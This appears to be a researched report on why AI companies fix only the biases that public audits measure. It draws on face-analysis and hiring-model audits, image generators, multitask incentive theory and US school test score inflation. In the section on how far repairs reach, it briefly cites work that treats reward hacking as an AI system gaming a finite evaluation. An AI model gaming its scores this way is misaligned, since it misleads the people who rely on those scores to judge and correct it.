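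With these details, the anti-bias instructions stopped working reliably. Interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, and the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An auditor who checked only for prejudice against Black applicants or women would have missed this bias. The tests covered commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as open ones.

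They also found a repair that carried over well to realistic tests. Using simple artificial examples, they identified patterns in the open models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models assessed applicants. The remaining differences were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%, including in the realistic tests, and the models lost little of their general ability. Outside researchers made this repair in a laboratory, so it shows that broad repairs are possible, but not that companies make them. It also requires access to a model's internal workings.

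### Image generators

OpenAI announced in July 2022 that its image generator, DALL-E 2, would show a wider range of people when a prompt did not specify race or gender. Its successor, DALL-E 3, often avoided the usual stereotypes in pictures of one person, but *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) found that they appeared when the prompt was for two people in contrasting roles. As with "CEO United States", a small change to the request exposed a fault that the simpler request no longer showed. However, the two-person images had not been measured earlier, so the comparison between the two kinds of prompt can't show whether those images had also improved.

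A repair can also be applied too broadly. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after the chatbot produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

Two years later, a different Google model had nearly the opposite fault. In January 2026, Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic". Each model produced 400 images per prompt. More than 96% of the people looked white in both models' images. Google's images mostly showed women and OpenAI's mostly showed men. The software that assigned these labels makes mistakes, but hardly enough to produce a result this lopsided.

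Balestrio connected to both models directly, as a software developer would. Consumer apps can add instructions to a user's prompt before it reaches the model, so Gemini and ChatGPT users may see a different mix.

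## Why might a company fix only what was measured?

Engineers have limited time, and a public audit makes it more rewarding to spend that time on what was measured. Economists have studied the same problem in workers who have several duties but earn bonuses for only some of them. Their theory suggests that a repair can also help people and tasks the audit didn't test, if the same work benefits them. Otherwise, the repair may take time away from them.

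Raji and colleagues point out that a narrow audit concentrates a company's efforts on the most serious risks, although it also lets the company "overfit improvements to the specified tasks".

### A worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone when the employer can measure only some parts of the job. A factory that pays workers for each item they make will get more items, but the workers may let quality slip or neglect the machines. Critics had raised a similar objection to paying teachers by their pupils' test scores.

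An audited company is in much the same position. Call its effort on audited performance *a* and its effort on unaudited performance *b*. Each unit of *a* earns *p*, perhaps through good press, and each unit of *b* earns *q*, mostly from satisfied customers. In a simplified version of the model, the company chooses *a* and *b* to make this as large as possible:

pa + qb − (a² + b² + 2kab)/2

The last part is the cost of the work, which grows faster than effort because the company makes the easiest improvements first. Work on either kind of performance also affects the cost of work on the other, raising it if the number *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, is positive and lowering it if *k* is negative.

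The company adds effort of each kind until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when a + kb = p and b + ka = q. Solving these equations for *b* gives:

b = (q − kp) ÷ (1 − k²)

The table shows what happens when the reward for audited performance doubles while *q* stays at 1.

| | Audited effort, p = 1 | Audited effort, p = 2 | Unaudited effort, p = 1 | Unaudited effort, p = 2 |
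|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.4 | 0.71 | 1.90 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| k = 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| k = −0.4 | 1.67 | 2.86 | 1.67 | 2.14 |

With *k* at 0.4, doubling the reward for audited work cuts unaudited effort by two-thirds, and at a reward of 2.5 the company would stop unaudited work. With *k* at −0.4, the same doubling raises unaudited effort by more than a quarter, even though the reward for unaudited work stays the same.

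If performance rises in proportion to effort, the transfer ratio in this model is −k. The ratio can't go below −1, so the model doesn't cover the speech recogniser whose fine-tuning gave a ratio of about −7. That result looks more like a technical failure than a choice between two tasks.

An audit can still benefit users overall when unaudited performance falls. In the first row, the company adds 1.19 units of audited effort and drops 0.48 units of unaudited effort. Users are worse off only if a unit of unaudited effort is worth more than 2.5 times as much to them as a unit of audited effort.

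Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract may contain no bonus. A homeowner who pays a builder extra for finishing on time may get careless work, and could do better with a fixed price if the builder would do a reasonable amount of careful work without a bonus. Before 2018, face analysis companies faced no public audit of this kind, and their products still worked badly for darker-skinned women. It is therefore not clear that weaker public pressure would have led to broader repairs.

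### What makes k positive or negative

The two kinds of work compete when they need the same engineers, the same computing time or a place in the same release. A team with a month to respond to a bad headline will probably postpone something else, which makes *k* positive.

When two problems share a cause, *k* is negative. If a company's gender classifier and age estimator both do badly because the training data contain few darker-skinned women, one new collection of photographs can help with both. Once the company has paid for the photographs to fix one system, fixing the other costs less.

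How a company organises its staff also affects what it fixes. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. A software company could similarly protect its other work by having a separate team respond to audits. But if the teams rarely talk, the people working on age may never use the photographs that the gender team collected.

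Nursing homes provide some evidence of how organisations respond in practice. In 2002 the US government began publishing some measures of their quality but not others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published measures improved while unpublished ones got worse. Lu found no sign that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they had probably redirected existing effort. Profit doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because nonprofit homes responded in the same way, according to Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*

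Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of public reporting on unreported quality of care*, found that unreported aspects of care for patients who had left hospital improved overall but got worse in low-ranking nursing homes. Perhaps the better homes fixed shared causes, such as poor staffing, while the weaker ones moved staff from one duty to another. The value of *k* may similarly vary between AI companies, which would fit the finding that Microsoft's repair carried over to new faces much better than Megvii's.

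Some responses to inspections don't last. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that during an inspection, American nursing homes brought in more and better staff, admitted fewer people and temporarily discharged more, but nearly all of these changes ended as soon as it did. The inspection ratings still helped predict which homes were better.

Nursing care gets worse as soon as staff turn to something else, but a face classifier doesn't lose accuracy when engineers stop working on it. A positive *k* would therefore mostly show up as missed improvements. A follow-up audit would find unaudited performance unchanged, and only a comparison with similar companies could show that it would otherwise have risen.

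### How far different repairs should reach

A company also has some choice over *k*, because it can make a broad repair or a narrow one. The narrow repair may be cheaper.

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) applied the several-task model to developers of language models. For each of roughly 15,000 test questions, they estimated the cheapest way to improve a small model's answer. Fine-tuning on example answers was cheapest for half of the questions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, for about a third. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, was cheapest for 14%. Pretraining is the most general of the three methods, so a developer that wants to raise a published score cheaply will often have a reason to choose a more targeted one. However, the study didn't measure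 whether gains on one question spread to others, and its models were far smaller than frontier models.

A company that wants to fix a problem broadly may still fix it only narrowly, because training improves whatever score the engineers use. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats this as another case of the same economic problem, with the AI system as the worker and its designer as the employer.

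More varied training data should bring the broadest improvement. Photographs of darker-skinned women of many ages and in many kinds of light could improve gender classification, age estimation and face detection if the company retrains all three systems. The benefit will be smaller if the new photographs closely resemble the auditor's, which is one possible explanation for Megvii's results.

Retraining only on the group in the audit should help with new photographs of that group, but whether it helps anyone else depends on the cause of the fault. Retraining DeepFace on a few cricketers also helped women in other photo collections, because its fault affected women in general. Neurotechnology greatly improved its age estimates for African boys but barely improved them for boys from other regions, and nobody outside the company knows how it made that repair.

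A new threshold applies to every photograph, including those that nobody tested. Suppose a product labels a face "female" if its score is at least 0.5, and that 8% of women and 2% of men score between 0.4 and 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduces the error rate by eight percentage points for women and raises it by two for men. This trade-off helps only women who scored just below the old threshold. A small change to the threshold would have done little for IBM's 2018 service, which gave darker-skinned women mostly extreme scores.

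A rule written for one query or label usually applies only to that query or label. If Google adjusted only the results for "CEO", it would have left the results for "CEO United States" unchanged. But engineers can write more general rules, such as the one that has Google Translate offer both "she" and "he" translations.

Removing a feature ends its errors for everyone, including groups that no auditor had considered, but it doesn't fix other features with the same underlying weakness. Microsoft's decision to retire gender classification would not, by itself, help its software detect the faces it had missed.

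### When a repair makes something else worse

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested what happens to the worst-served group when engineers try to help it. They trained two kinds of neural network to classify gender on each of three public photo collections, then grouped the photos by combinations of personal characteristics, such as race and age, and conditions, such as lighting and image quality. On one collection, a network was right 92% of the time overall but 66% of the time for the group it classified least accurately.

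The researchers tried six repairs on each combination of network and collection. All six involved retraining, either on altered photographs or with more emphasis on small or badly served groups. In these 36 attempts, accuracy for the worst-served group rose 20 times, stayed the same six times and fell ten times.

Some repairs lowered accuracy, either alone or in combination. In one test, varying the brightness and sharpness of the training photographs raised the worst group's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.3%, and showing the network more photographs from small groups made no difference. Doing both lowered it to 68.6%. In another test, a method that concentrates on whichever group is doing worst narrowed the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy by almost ten points, but about three of those points came from a fall in overall accuracy.

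Chance could explain many of these changes. The groups appear to be tiny, since 71.7% matches 33 correct answers out of 46 and 68.6% matches 24 out of 35. The different sizes also suggest that a different group was worst after the repair. The researchers trained each version only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs.

Chance also makes the worst of many groups look worse than it is. If the true accuracy were 92% for each of a hundred groups of 35 people, the lowest measured accuracy would probably be about 80%. Aslam and colleagues found gaps larger than these 12 points on two of the three collections, so chance probably doesn't explain all of either gap.

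Aslam and colleagues concluded that no repair was consistently the best, but giving errors on rare groups more weight during training improved the worst-performing group's accuracy in five of the six tests and left it unchanged in the other. Overall accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points, so helping one group doesn't have to mean harming another.

### Equal averages can hide unequal groups

An audit can also miss a disparity because of how it groups people. Suppose a test includes equal numbers of people from four groups, with these error rates:

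| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Darker-skinned | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a product fails one in five lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men, but fails other people less often, an auditor who reported results separately by gender and by skin tone could find no gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The problem can arise deliberately or by accident.

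Gender Shades reported all four combinations, so it would have revealed the pattern in this example. But a similar pattern could exist within one of its groups, for instance between older and younger darker-skinned women.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) looked for the problem in four real datasets. The tasks included predicting which communities had high rates of violent crime and which law students would pass the bar exam. The researchers trained programs to have similar false positive rates for groups defined by one characteristic at a time. A false positive is a wrong "yes", such as labelling a low-crime community as high-crime.

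On three of the four datasets, the simpler method left much larger hidden disparities than a method that looked for them directly. On the fourth, the law school data, it did almost as well. The simpler method also reduced hidden disparities somewhat on every dataset except the one about students' course performance, so repairs for the named groups usually carried over in part. The researchers measured this on the training data, so the results might be worse for new people.

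### How to search for hidden groups

To use Kearns and colleagues' method, an auditor needs the product's decisions, the correct answers and each person's characteristics, but no access to the software. To look for unequal false positives, the auditor takes everyone whose correct answer is "no" and trains a second program to predict the product's decisions from their characteristics alone. If the second program predicts better than always guessing the same answer would, the people it picks out form a group that the product treats differently.

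The method scores each group by multiplying its share of the population by the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate. A group that makes up 10% of the population, with a rate that differs by 26 points, scores 0.1 × 0.26, or 0.026.

The researchers also used the search to repair the product. After each search, they retrained it with a penalty for the disparity they had just found, kept the penalties from earlier rounds, and searched again. On the crime data, this reduced the worst score from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the product's overall error rate rose from 12% to 16%.

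The early rounds show why one repair may not be enough. In a simpler test on the same data, the program at first gave more false alarms for mostly white communities. By the seventh round it gave more for mostly Black ones, and by the thirteenth the disparity had switched back. After about 1,300 rounds, it had almost disappeared for every group the researchers checked. A company that makes only one repair after one audit could reverse a disparity, as in the seventh round, without removing it.

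Failing to find a disparity in this search doesn't prove that there is none. Kearns and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can find the worst group in every case. Their experiments used linear regression, which gives each characteristic its own weight and would miss the disparity in the four-group example above, because neither gender nor skin type predicts errors there by itself. An auditor could add a separate variable for each combination of characteristics, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and 18 produce 262,144.

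Small groups also get little weight. A group that makes up 1% of the population and has a false positive rate 50 percentage points above average scores 0.005, the same as a group that makes up 10% with a difference of five points. This weighting keeps a few unlucky results from dominating the search, but it can hide severe failures on a small minority.

An auditor has to choose in advance which characteristics define the groups it compares. If any set of people could count as a group, every imperfect product would fail the audit, because the people it misjudged would themselves be a group. The auditor also can't find a fault related to a characteristic that nobody recorded. For example, the Gender Shades results could not have revealed a weakness on unsmiling faces unless someone had noted each person's expression.

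## What did school testing show about score gains that do not transfer?

Researchers who retest AI products usually lack an earlier score on anything the first audit left out, but education researchers in the United States have often had one. Many states and districts have rewarded or penalised schools based on test scores, while pupils in the same places also took tests with no consequences for anyone. Scores usually rose much faster on the tests used to reward or penalise schools. In the best-known comparisons, gains on the other tests were at most about half as large, and sometimes there were none.

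### How scores rise faster than knowledge

A test can cover only a small part of a subject. Suppose a year of mathematics contains 200 skills and the test includes 40 of them. A pupil who has mastered half of all the skills, and doesn't know which ones will come up, should score about 50%. The score is then a fair estimate of what the pupil knows.

Now suppose that the same 40 skills come up every year, and the teacher drills them until the pupil masters them all. The score doubles to 100%, but the pupil's share of the whole subject rises only from 50% to 60%. If the drilling takes time in which the pupil would have learned 20 other skills, the score still doubles, but the pupil knows no more mathematics in total than they would have without the drilling. This is score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in the ability the test is meant to measure.

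States often try to match their tests closely to the official curriculum. The Harvard education researcher Daniel Koretz argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005) that this doesn't prevent score inflation. In the example, the curriculum includes the other 160 skills as well as the 40.

Researchers check for inflation with an audit test, a second, low-stakes test of the same subject. They usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the US government has run since 1969. NAEP tests a sample of schools, and trained administrators give it instead of the class teacher. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the full set can cover much more of the subject. Schools have little reason to prepare for NAEP because it gives no scores for individual pupils or schools. Researchers divide the gain on NAEP by the gain on the state's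 own test to get a transfer ratio.

### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor, unnamed urban school district. The district gave its third-graders one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a similar, newer one from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

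The scores below are for mathematics in the median school. They are grade equivalents, so 4.3 is the typical score of a pupil three months into fourth grade.

| Mathematics | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 4.25 | not given | 3.83 |
| New test | not given | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Published scores fell when the test changed and then fully recovered. But on the old test, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind pupils in 1986.

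This doesn't prove that third-graders had become worse at mathematics, because the 1986 score was probably also inflated by years of preparation for the old test. A transfer ratio calculated from these figures would be negative, but it would reflect both what pupils failed to learn and what their teachers had stopped rehearsing.

The results are easier to interpret for the roughly 750 pupils who took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil ranked at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and the 51st on the old one. The gap was 13 percentile points in vocabulary and only 4 in reading. It also varied a great deal between schools. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test, and one scored more than three years lower.

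The researchers then gave pupils two other tests. One was a second version of the district's new test, with different questions in the same style, and pupils scored within two percentile points of their official results. The other covered the same content but included open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. These are harder, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty using results from two other districts. Pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 lower in reading.

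The pupils had therefore learned something more general than the answers to particular questions, but what they learned depended on the style of the test. A held-out test in the same style would have shown no score inflation. Megvii's fix may have had a similar limit, since Face++ did well on parliamentary portraits but badly on another set of studio portraits.

Studies like this need the cooperation of the people they might embarrass. Another district withdrew a few weeks before the researchers were due to test its pupils, because of the political risk if anyone identified it.

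### Kentucky, Texas and other states

In the 1990s Kentucky paid rewards to schools whose scores improved on its new state test, KIRIS. It put the entire staff of the worst-rated schools on probation and sent in an experienced educator to evaluate them (Education Week, 1998). From 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but slipped slightly on the national NAEP test (Education Week, 2008). In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1998) found that mathematics gains on KIRIS were about four times those on NAEP.

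Kentucky teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* credited the early score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Texas used its test, the TAAS, to decide who could graduate from high school and to evaluate teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these gains with those on NAEP, a national test. They measured both in standard deviations, which show how widely pupils' scores are spread, and found that gains on the TAAS were roughly two to six times those on NAEP.

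Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable inflation in several other states too, including some with quite different testing systems.

| | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, reading, grade 4, 1992–94 | large | slight fall | just below 0 |
| Kentucky, mathematics | about 4 times NAEP's | | about 0.25 |
| Texas, reading, grade 4, white pupils, 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
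| Texas, reading, grade 4, pupils of colour, 1994–98 | up to 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

National progress inflates the Texas ratios. Reading scores were rising across the country, by about 0.05 standard deviations for white fourth-graders. Subtracting that from both gains for white pupils in Texas lowers the ratio from 0.42 to about 0.3. Pupils of colour in Texas gained no more on NAEP than pupils of colour elsewhere, so none of their extra gain on the TAAS shows up on NAEP. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas improved substantially more than the nation did on NAEP, although much less than it did on the TAAS.

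The two tests showed opposite trends in the score gap between white and Black pupils in Texas. On NAEP, the gap in average fourth-grade reading scores was about one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On the TAAS, it had shrunk to about half a standard deviation. A small part of that narrowing may have occurred because the TAAS was easy and many white pupils, already close to full marks, had little room to improve.

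Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. Schools that did well on one of these three tests usually did well on the other two, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average TAAS mathematics score had almost no correlation (0.02) with its average on another mathematics test. With only 20 schools, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.45, and the schools weren't chosen to represent the state. Even so, parents who used TAAS results to pick one of these schools would have learned very little about how its pupils did on the other tests.

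Shortly before the Texas paper came out, another team at the same research institute, RAND, praised the state's results on NAEP. The two reports, which Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* set against each other, conflict less than the headlines suggested. The other team compared states after adjusting for their pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues compared Texas's gains on the TAAS with its gains on NAEP. Texas schools could therefore have been better than similar schools elsewhere and still have had inflated TAAS scores.

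### How far to trust the ratios

Some of the shortfall comes from differences in what the tests cover, not from inflation. If a state teaches and tests things that NAEP hardly covers, real improvement in those things will barely show on NAEP. Klein and colleagues quote the testing expert Robert Linn, who warned that a divergence "does not prove that NAEP is right and the state assessment is misleading".

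Pass rates can also produce a false ratio, which is why Klein and colleagues avoided them. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, point out that many comparisons confuse the trend in scores with the choice of pass mark. Suppose pupils improve by 0.2 standard deviations on both tests. If the state's pass mark is at the initial average score, its pass rate rises by 8 percentage points, from 50% to 58%. If NAEP's pass mark is 1.5 standard deviations above the initial average, its pass rate rises by 3 points, from about 7% to 10%. The ratio of the NAEP increase to the state increase is 0.38, although the whole gain transferred.

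Results on the audit test can also mislead if some people are left out. When Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose in 1998, critics asked whether schools had excluded more pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher estimated the missing pupils' results from similar pupils' scores on the state test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. In Texas, exclusions had risen, as had the numbers of pupils who dropped out or repeated a year. Klein and colleagues thought that these changes might have inflated even the small gains on NAEP. IBM's 3.46% error rate had a similar weakness, because it left out the people the software was unsure about.

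### What schools did to raise scores

Some teachers spent less time on material the test left out, as the several-task model in the previous section predicts. In Kentucky, nearly three-quarters of principals said they had encouraged teachers "a great deal" to focus on content likely to be in the test, and about 40% of teachers said they had worked hard to match their lessons to it. Koretz gave these figures to the British teachers' magazine Tes (Barker 2019, *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?*).

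Teachers can only do this if they can predict what the test will cover. Jennings and Bearak, in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), analysed each question in the mathematics and English tests of three states. A small number of the skills in each state's curriculum accounted for a large share of the marks year after year, while other skills were never tested. Pupils did better on the skills that had carried more marks in earlier years. Teachers may also consider those skills the most important and would have taught them thoroughly anyway, so some of this difference may not be a response to the test.

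Schools can also drill the style of the questions. Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's had similar wording, diagrams and topics. Some schools hired outside contractors to help pupils prepare. Jacob compared individual questions on the TAAS and NAEP and found that differences in format and the skills tested could explain why fourth-graders had improved so much more on the TAAS, but could not explain the eighth-graders' results.

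The rules for judging schools can give them more reason to help some pupils than others. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, schools were judged mainly on how many pupils reached a pass mark called "proficient". A school got credit for helping a pupil reach that mark, but not for helping a very weak pupil improve slightly and still fall short.

A school could satisfy the accountability rules by getting only a few more pupils to pass. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, give the example of a school where 50 of 100 pupils pass and the target is 75. An alternative rule accepted the school if it reduced the number of failing pupils by a tenth, so it needed only five more passes. California's allowance for statistical error cut that to two.

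*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared Chicago fifth-graders who took the state test in 2002, after the Act had attached consequences to it, with earlier fifth-graders with similar starting scores who took it when little depended on it. Pupils in the middle of the range did better in both reading and mathematics under the Act. The weakest pupils did not, and the results for the strongest were mixed. The paper found much the same pattern after Chicago introduced its own penalties in 1996.

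An AI audit that reports only whether a product passes an accuracy threshold for each group would give companies the same incentive to work on the groups just below the threshold and leave the worst-served group for later. Small groups could be left out altogether. Under the 2001 Act, most states counted a group separately only if a school had a minimum number of its members, most often 30. Where the minimum was 30, a school with 29 low-income pupils wasn't held accountable for their results as a group.

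Later rules reduced the problem. From 2011, about a quarter of the states with waivers from the Act used measures such as an index that gave half a point for a pupil at the level below proficient, and about half measured each pupil's progress.

Klein and colleagues mention documented cases of cheating by schools across the country, including in Texas, where teachers gave the TAAS to their own classes. They didn't know how much of the state's gain came from cheating. Comparisons with NAEP can't show how much either, because correcting pupils' answers and drilling pupils for the test both raise only the state score.

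### Was lax security the real cause?

Richard Phelps, a testing specialist who has worked in test development, thinks education researchers have blamed the wrong thing for score gains that do not transfer. The main evidence in Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* comes from John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician who discovered in 1987 that every state was reporting that its elementary school pupils scored above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

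School districts bought these tests from publishers and gave them without supervision. Staff could read the questions beforehand, allow extra time, reuse one version for years and mark the answers. According to Phelps, only one of the tests had legal consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Scores were most inflated in states whose pupils generally did badly, whether or not the state had a separate high-stakes test. Phelps concludes that lax security caused the inflation, regardless of the stakes.

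Much of this dispute is about what "high stakes" means. Koretz told Tes that a test can be high-stakes without formal rewards or penalties, as long as teachers believe the scores are what will matter for them. Phelps objects that this definition covers practically every test a school system gives, since newspapers report them all. His criticism of the term is fair, but the evidence is still rather discouraging for public audits of AI. Audited companies often face bad publicity but no legal penalty. Those school superintendents were in roughly the same position, and that pressure was enough to inflate their scores.

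Critics of these studies also distrust low-stakes scores, because pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues reply that low effort would depress NAEP scores by about the same amount each year, so it would not affect the gains unless pupils tried less and less over time. The 1991 study tested the objection directly with the second version of the district's test, which didn't count. Pupils did as well on it as on the official one, but only about 135 pupils took it, and they were unusually good at mathematics.

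The same check is evidence against cheating as the main explanation in that district. If teachers had leaked the questions or corrected the answers, pupils should have done worse on the researchers' version. Practice from taking the official test a few weeks earlier might have raised their scores on that version, but it would have had to offset the effect of cheating almost exactly.

Phelps's criticism is harder to dismiss when applied to the comparisons between states. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research* argues that such studies don't control for how schools administer the tests, and in Texas class teachers gave one test while outsiders usually gave the other. Jacob's fourth-grade results suggest teaching rather than cheating, because a teacher who changed answers would have no reason to favour the skills and formats that were more common on the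 TAAS. Cheating could have contributed to the eighth-grade gains, which remain unexplained.

Nonpartisan Education Review also argues that coaching has only modest effects in experiments, and cites a government summary of research on preparing for college admission tests. Preparation courses typically last weeks, but a school can reorganise its lessons around a test for years. A review of one of Koretz's books, also in Nonpartisan Education Review, says that most state tests cover the whole curriculum, with at least one question on every required skill. Jennings and Bearak found otherwise in the three states they studied. Even a test that covers every required skill can be predictable if, for example, its question on two-digit addition always takes the same form.

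The two explanations are more compatible than either side suggests. Pressure gives people a reason to raise scores by any means, and lax security makes one of those means easier. Stricter security would have stopped superintendents from reusing an old test, but teachers could still have dropped topics that never appeared on the tests.

### Unfamiliar questions inside the real test

Koretz and Béguin proposed a different check in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (2010), in which a state would put some audit questions into the high-stakes test itself. These questions would cover skills the test had neglected, or test familiar skills in an unfamiliar way. For example, if the test has always shown a line on a graph and asked for its slope, an audit question might give two points on the line and no graph.

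Pupils would answer both kinds of question in the same room on the same day, with the same reason to try, so differences in effort or supervision could no longer explain a gap in the scores. A state would also get results for each school, which NAEP can't provide.

Audit questions may be harder for everyone, which makes inflation difficult to measure. If pupils at one school get 70% of the usual questions and 60% of the audit questions right, while pupils at another get 70% and 45%, the second school's score is probably more inflated, but nobody can tell how much of the first school's ten-point difference is inflation. Measuring that would require a baseline from before the pressure began, or a group of similar pupils whose teachers had no reason to prepare them.

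Koretz, Jennings and colleagues reported the first three trials of the method in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016). They used New York State's mathematics tests and found signs of score inflation. The method needs a steady supply of new questions, because teachers can prepare for an audit question once they have seen it. New questions are expensive and difficult to write, which Koretz told Tes is part of why the tests became predictable.

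## When did pressure from school tests produce real learning?

Pupils can learn more even while their test scores are inflated. After the No Child Left Behind Act, American fourth-graders scored higher in mathematics on the national NAEP test, which had no consequences for their schools. In Texas, pressure to avoid the worst school rating made weak pupils more likely to attend college, but pressure to earn a good rating made them less likely to. Florida schools with failing grades raised scores both on a test that counted and on one that didn't.

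### No Child Left Behind and the national test

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required every state to test pupils each year and penalise schools that kept missing their targets. It applied to the whole country at once, so researchers had no unaffected states for comparison. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) instead compared states where the penalties were new with the roughly half of states that already had similar ones, where the law changed much less. If the penalties worked, NAEP scores should have risen further above their earlier trend in the states where penalties were new.

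A law can cause a sudden jump in scores, faster progress each year, or both. Dee and Jacob measured each group of states against its own trend from the 1990s and added the two kinds of change together:

effect by 2007 = extra jump + 5 × extra gain per year

If scores in the newly penalised states jumped three points more than in the other states, and their yearly growth then rose by 0.8 points more, the effect after five years would be 3 + 5 × 0.8, or 7 points. The preferred estimates also account for when each state introduced penalties, and compare a state that had none before the law with one that introduced them in 1997.

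| NAEP subject | Estimated effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.23 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.10, possibly due to chance |
| Reading, grade 4 | small, possibly due to chance |
| Reading, grade 8 | none detected, with limited data |
| Science, grades 4 and 8 | none detected |

A gain of 0.23 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Fourth-graders improved in all five areas of mathematics that NAEP covers, though more in algebra and arithmetic (0.26 each) than in geometry (0.17) or measurement (0.16). The average gain was about seven NAEP points. The weakest pupils gained the most, and strong pupils gained about four points less than they did. In Chicago, by contrast, the weakest pupils had not benefited.

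The reading result is less reliable than the mathematics result. Reading scores fell in 1994 and rose sharply in 2002, before the penalties took effect, so there was no steady trend to project forward.

Science matters here because schools were rated almost entirely on reading and mathematics. In one survey, 71% of school districts said they had cut elementary school teaching time in at least one other subject to make room for these two. Dee and Jacob could rule out a change in science scores of more than about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, so the improvement in mathematics did not noticeably harm or help science.

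The estimates rely on trends from only three rounds of mathematics tests, in 1992, 1996 and 2000. Dee and Jacob checked whether poverty, household income or the share of pupils left out of NAEP had changed differently in the two groups of states, and found no sign that they had. An earlier study by Lee made a similar comparison and concluded that the law had no effect. Dee and Jacob reply that Lee had data only up to 2005 and missed several states that already had penalties. They add that Lee's estimate for fourth-grade mathematics was positive, though it became statistically uncertain after further adjustments.

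Studies with other comparison groups also found some real learning. Ballou and Springer compared grades in which the law took effect in different years, and found gains on a low-stakes test in seven states, particularly among weaker pupils. *Under Pressure* (Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, 2014) compared very similar schools that faced different risks of failure because their states had different rules. The pressure had positive or neutral effects on reading, mathematics, science and pupils' enjoyment of learning.

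The states' own results may still have been inaccurate. Dee and Jacob cite an analysis by Fuller and colleagues, which found that the gap between state and NAEP results had widened since the law. State scores could have risen partly because pupils knew more mathematics and partly because schools had prepared them for a particular test.

### College and earnings in Texas

A low-stakes test still measures only test performance. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) tracked whether almost 890,000 pupils who entered Texas high schools between 1995 and 1999 went to college in the state, and what they earned there at 25. These pupils took the TAAS, the test whose scores had risen much faster than the state's NAEP scores.

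Texas rated each high school by the pass rate of its lowest-scoring group of pupils in its weakest subject, which was nearly always mathematics. To avoid being rated "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in 1995, and the minimum rose by five points a year to 50% in 2000. A school that could expect 35% of its weakest group to pass was safe in 1995 and in danger by 1997. Deming and colleagues predicted each school's risk from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores, then compared year groups at the same school that had faced different risks.

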